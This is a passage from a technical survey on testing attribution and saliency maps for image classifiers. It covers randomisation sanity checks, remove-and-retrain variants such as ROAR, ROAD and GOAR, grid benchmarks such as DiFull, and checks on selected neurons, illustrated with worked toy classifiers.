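Passing the test is weak evidence that a map is right. In the earlier function $f = x_1 + 100x_2$, $x_2$ is zero in every image and its weight is left over from the start of training. Randomising the weights replaces 100 with some other number, so the gradient map changes and passes, although $x_2$ never affected a prediction. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new transformer design and took the low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation as a sign that the original maps show what the model responds to, which is more than the test can establish.

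Failing the check is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. If an image contains a single object, a correct map for the trained network and an edge-like map from a random one may both trace that object and so look alike. The fix was to put two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and train one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so that correct maps for the two networks have to differ. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. They highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network.

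### Removing what the map marks

Other tests delete the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest and measure how much performance drops. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), published by Hooker and colleagues in 2019, sets the top-ranked pixels of every image to a fixed value and trains a new network on the altered images. A large drop in accuracy is evidence that the attribution is good. A later variant, DiffROAR, also trains a new network on altered images.

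ROAR retrains the network after deleting the marked pixels, so it measures whether those pixels carry class information, not whether the original classifier used them. For example, if snow predicts "husky", deleting the snow will lower the new network's accuracy even if the original classifier ignored it.

The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. If a map outlines a dog, deleting the marked pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognise. Remove-and-debias (ROAD) hides the hole by filling it with a noisy blend of the neighbouring pixels. Eval-X instead scores the images with a network trained on images with randomly hidden pixels.

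Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, identified a problem that affects all three tests. Suppose that two classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second, and by almost nothing in the third. An accurate attribution would be $(1, 2, 0)$, and a worse one would be $(2, 1, 0)$. A network can separate the classes as long as either of the first two pixels survives, so accuracy falls only after both have gone, and the two attributions get the same grade. GOAR avoids this by removing information gradually:

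1. Subtract the attribution, scaled to a chosen strength, from each image.
2. Add a little noise and use a diffusion model to turn the result back into a plausible image.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
4. Repeat with greater strengths, and count the images that the new networks have misclassified at any strength so far.

The second step is there because an attribution can point partly off the data manifold. Subtracting such an attribution adds a faint pattern to each image that no real image contains. The pattern depends on the class, so a new network can use it to predict the label. When Park and colleagues skipped the second step, the gradients of the new networks showed grid-like patterns, and every attribution method performed worse than a random vector.

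With the step included, GOAR clearly separated the methods on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, whereas ROAR and ROAD barely did so on the first two. On three tabular datasets with known ground truth, GOAR's scores correlated positively with the true quality of the attribution on all six measures, while ROAR's correlated negatively on all six.

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently did best under GOAR, even though most of the plain gradient's squared length lay off the manifold in the experiments of Bordt and colleagues. The diffusion model removes much of this off-manifold part before the images reach the new network, so GOAR mainly evaluates what is left. A method can therefore do well on GOAR and still produce a noisy map. Diffusion models may also miss off-manifold patterns that vary smoothly across the image.

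### Tests with a known answer

BlockMNIST and XAI-TRIS supply a right answer by using artificial images. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, obtained one from photographs by arranging four of them in a two-by-two grid. They used VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. For each class in the grid, they measured the share of the positive attribution that fell on the matching photograph:

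$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_j \sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

$A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution at pixel $p$, and $x_i$ is the matching photograph. A map that ignored the grid would score 0.25.

At the pixel level, the gradient methods scored little better than that. In the last convolutional layer, integrated gradients and gradient times activation did about as well as Grad-CAM, which researchers normally apply only there. Part of Grad-CAM's reputation for finding objects therefore comes from the layer rather than the formula, which matters when comparing pixel maps with neuron scores.

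A low score on the grid does not prove that the attribution is wrong, because the network processes all four photographs at once. In one example, the network's score for one breed of dog responded to features of another dog in the opposite corner. Feature leakage could have the same effect, since the network would respond to a dog in any of the four cells.

Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version, DiFull, in which the network processes each photograph separately and gives each its own output. Nothing outside the matching photograph can affect that output, so any attribution there is an error. They also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. Gradients were almost perfect, because the slope of an output with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Grad-CAM marked both photographs, because it gives a channel the same weight at every position. A channel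 that detects dogs therefore highlights every dog, even one that is not connected to the output. Multiplying gradient and activation at each position before summing the products avoids this error, which is a reason to score channels that way too.

DiFull identifies attributions to regions that can't affect the output. It can't test attributions within the matching photograph, because the object and its background are both connected to the output. It also can't detect leakage, because the disconnection removes it.

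Images with pasted objects test more directly whether attribution distinguishes object from background. BAM, a benchmark that Yang and Kim published in 2019, pastes objects onto scenes and trains one network to name the object and another to name the scene. On the same image, the object should receive more attribution in the first network than in the second. Edges, size and position are identical for both networks, so they cannot explain a difference. *Noise or Signal* makes a similar comparison informally. Gradient maps put more weight on the object for a network trained on random backgrounds than for one trained on ordinary photographs, but Xiao and colleagues showed only two pictures.

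### Checking selected neurons

Neurons require an extra check because someone must also decide what each selected neuron responds to. Moayeri and colleagues tested the practice of labelling neurons from heatmaps, using the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Within a class, they took the ten training images that activated each neuron most, drew Grad-CAM maps of the neuron's activation, and measured how much the maps overlapped with the masks for each attribute. They then chose the neuron with the greatest overlap for each attribute.

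For floppy ears on dogs and wheels on cars, the labels also fit new images of the same class, with overlap usually above 0.5 (1 is perfect). When the researchers chose neurons without restricting the images to one class, the maps still looked reasonable, but the neurons' activations did not separate images with the attribute from images without it. A neuron can evidently fire on ears in dog photographs without being an ear detector.

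Three comparisons help to tell whether a selected "background neuron" reflects an error in the scoring rule or a habit of the classifier.

#### Random neurons

Ablating the selected neurons should change the output more than ablating random ones, as it did for the neurons that Kim and colleagues chose by gradient. The random neurons should come from the same layer and be active on the image. Otherwise, any selection would look good by comparison.

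#### Random weights

It is better to randomise only the layers after the selected one, so that each neuron keeps its activation and loses only its learned effect on the output. If the same neurons still rank first, their rank comes from their activations. Randomising the whole network would also change what every neuron responds to, making the rankings before and after impossible to compare.

Gradient times activation can easily rank a neuron first because it is very active, even when the weights are random. Suppose one neuron is ten times as active as each of ten others, and random weights give all eleven gradients drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero. The very active neuron then has the largest absolute score in about 85% of draws, compared with 9% if all were equally active. The very active "Elsewhere" feature that ranked first in the bird study by Gu and colleagues would be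 a good one to test with random weights.

#### Replaced objects and backgrounds

Pasting the same object onto a new background, and removing the object from the old one, shows what the classifier and the neuron each depend on. This requires recording the neuron's activation as well as the class score.

Here is how the outcomes differ in a made-up case. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, neuron $a$ responds to the dog and neuron $b$ is most active on the lawn. Twenty other neurons each add 0.05 to the score, whatever the picture. The classifier answers "dog" if the score is above 1.5. Take two possible classifiers:

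$$F_1 = \min(a, 1) + 0.1\,b + 1, \qquad F_2 = 0.1\min(a, 1) + b + 1$$

With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, $F_1$ and $F_2$ both give 2.1. In both, gradient times activation assigns zero to $a$ because of the ceiling, so $b$ ranks first, with a score of 0.1 in $F_1$ and 1 in $F_2$. The last column of the table also uses $F_2$, but with $b$ assumed to be an "Elsewhere" neuron, whose activation depends on the dog.

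| Change | $F_1$ | $F_2$, $b$ detects lawn | $F_2$, $b$ fires around dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1, dog | 2.1, dog | 2.1, dog |
| Ablate $b$ | 2.0, dog | 1.1, not dog | 1.1, not dog |
| Ablate $a$ | 1.1, not dog | 2.0, dog | 2.0, dog |
| Ablate one of the other twenty | 2.05, dog | 2.05, dog | 2.05, dog |
| Same dog on a road | 2.0, dog | 1.1, not dog | 2.1, dog |
| Same lawn without the dog | 1.1, not dog | 2.0, dog | 1.0, not dog |

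In the first classifier, the attribution is at fault, because removing the lawn neuron or the lawn hardly changes the output, while removing the dog changes the answer. In the second, the attribution is right and the classifier is at fault, because it classifies an empty lawn as a dog and fails to recognise a dog on a road. In the last column, both are sound, but labelling $b$ a lawn detector would be a mistake. Ablation alone can't distinguish the last two columns, because it gives the same numbers in both.

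The comparison with random neurons would have been misleading for $F_1$. Ablating $b$ lowers the score by 0.1, twice as much as ablating a random neuron, so the selection seems to have worked. The problem becomes visible only when someone also ablates $a$, which the rule rejected.

Swapping the background can lower accuracy even when the classifier uses the background only as a suppressor. The two-pixel classifier, for example, loses accuracy when each object gets a background from another image of any class, because the noise in the two pixels no longer matches. Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand help identify the cause by comparing backgrounds from the same class with backgrounds from other classes. If accuracy falls further with other classes, the classifier is using the background to predict the class. If it falls equally with both, the cause is a suppressor or damage from the pasting.

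A network may also have working object neurons even when it gives a wrong answer on a new background. Bersch and colleagues read a class prediction from each patch token of a ViT-B and found errors in which many patches had identified the object correctly. In the last layer, evidence for the object grew stronger in the patches, but the class token moved away from the right class. A rule that compared the top two classes, partly by how compactly their patches clustered, corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct predictions wrong. The researchers chose the rule's thresholds on the same images, so the gain may be smaller on others. When the network makes this kind of error, ablating an object neuron might have little effect on the answer even though the neuron detects the object.

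Once the swaps show that the classifier relies on the background, the training images may show where it learned to do so. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) scores each training image by how closely its gradient with respect to the network's weights matches the test image's. It then differentiates this score with respect to the training image's pixels to map the regions that influenced the prediction. Bacha and George report that the method exposed shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary attribution had missed. But the last step is a pixel gradient, so these maps need the same checks as other gradient maps.
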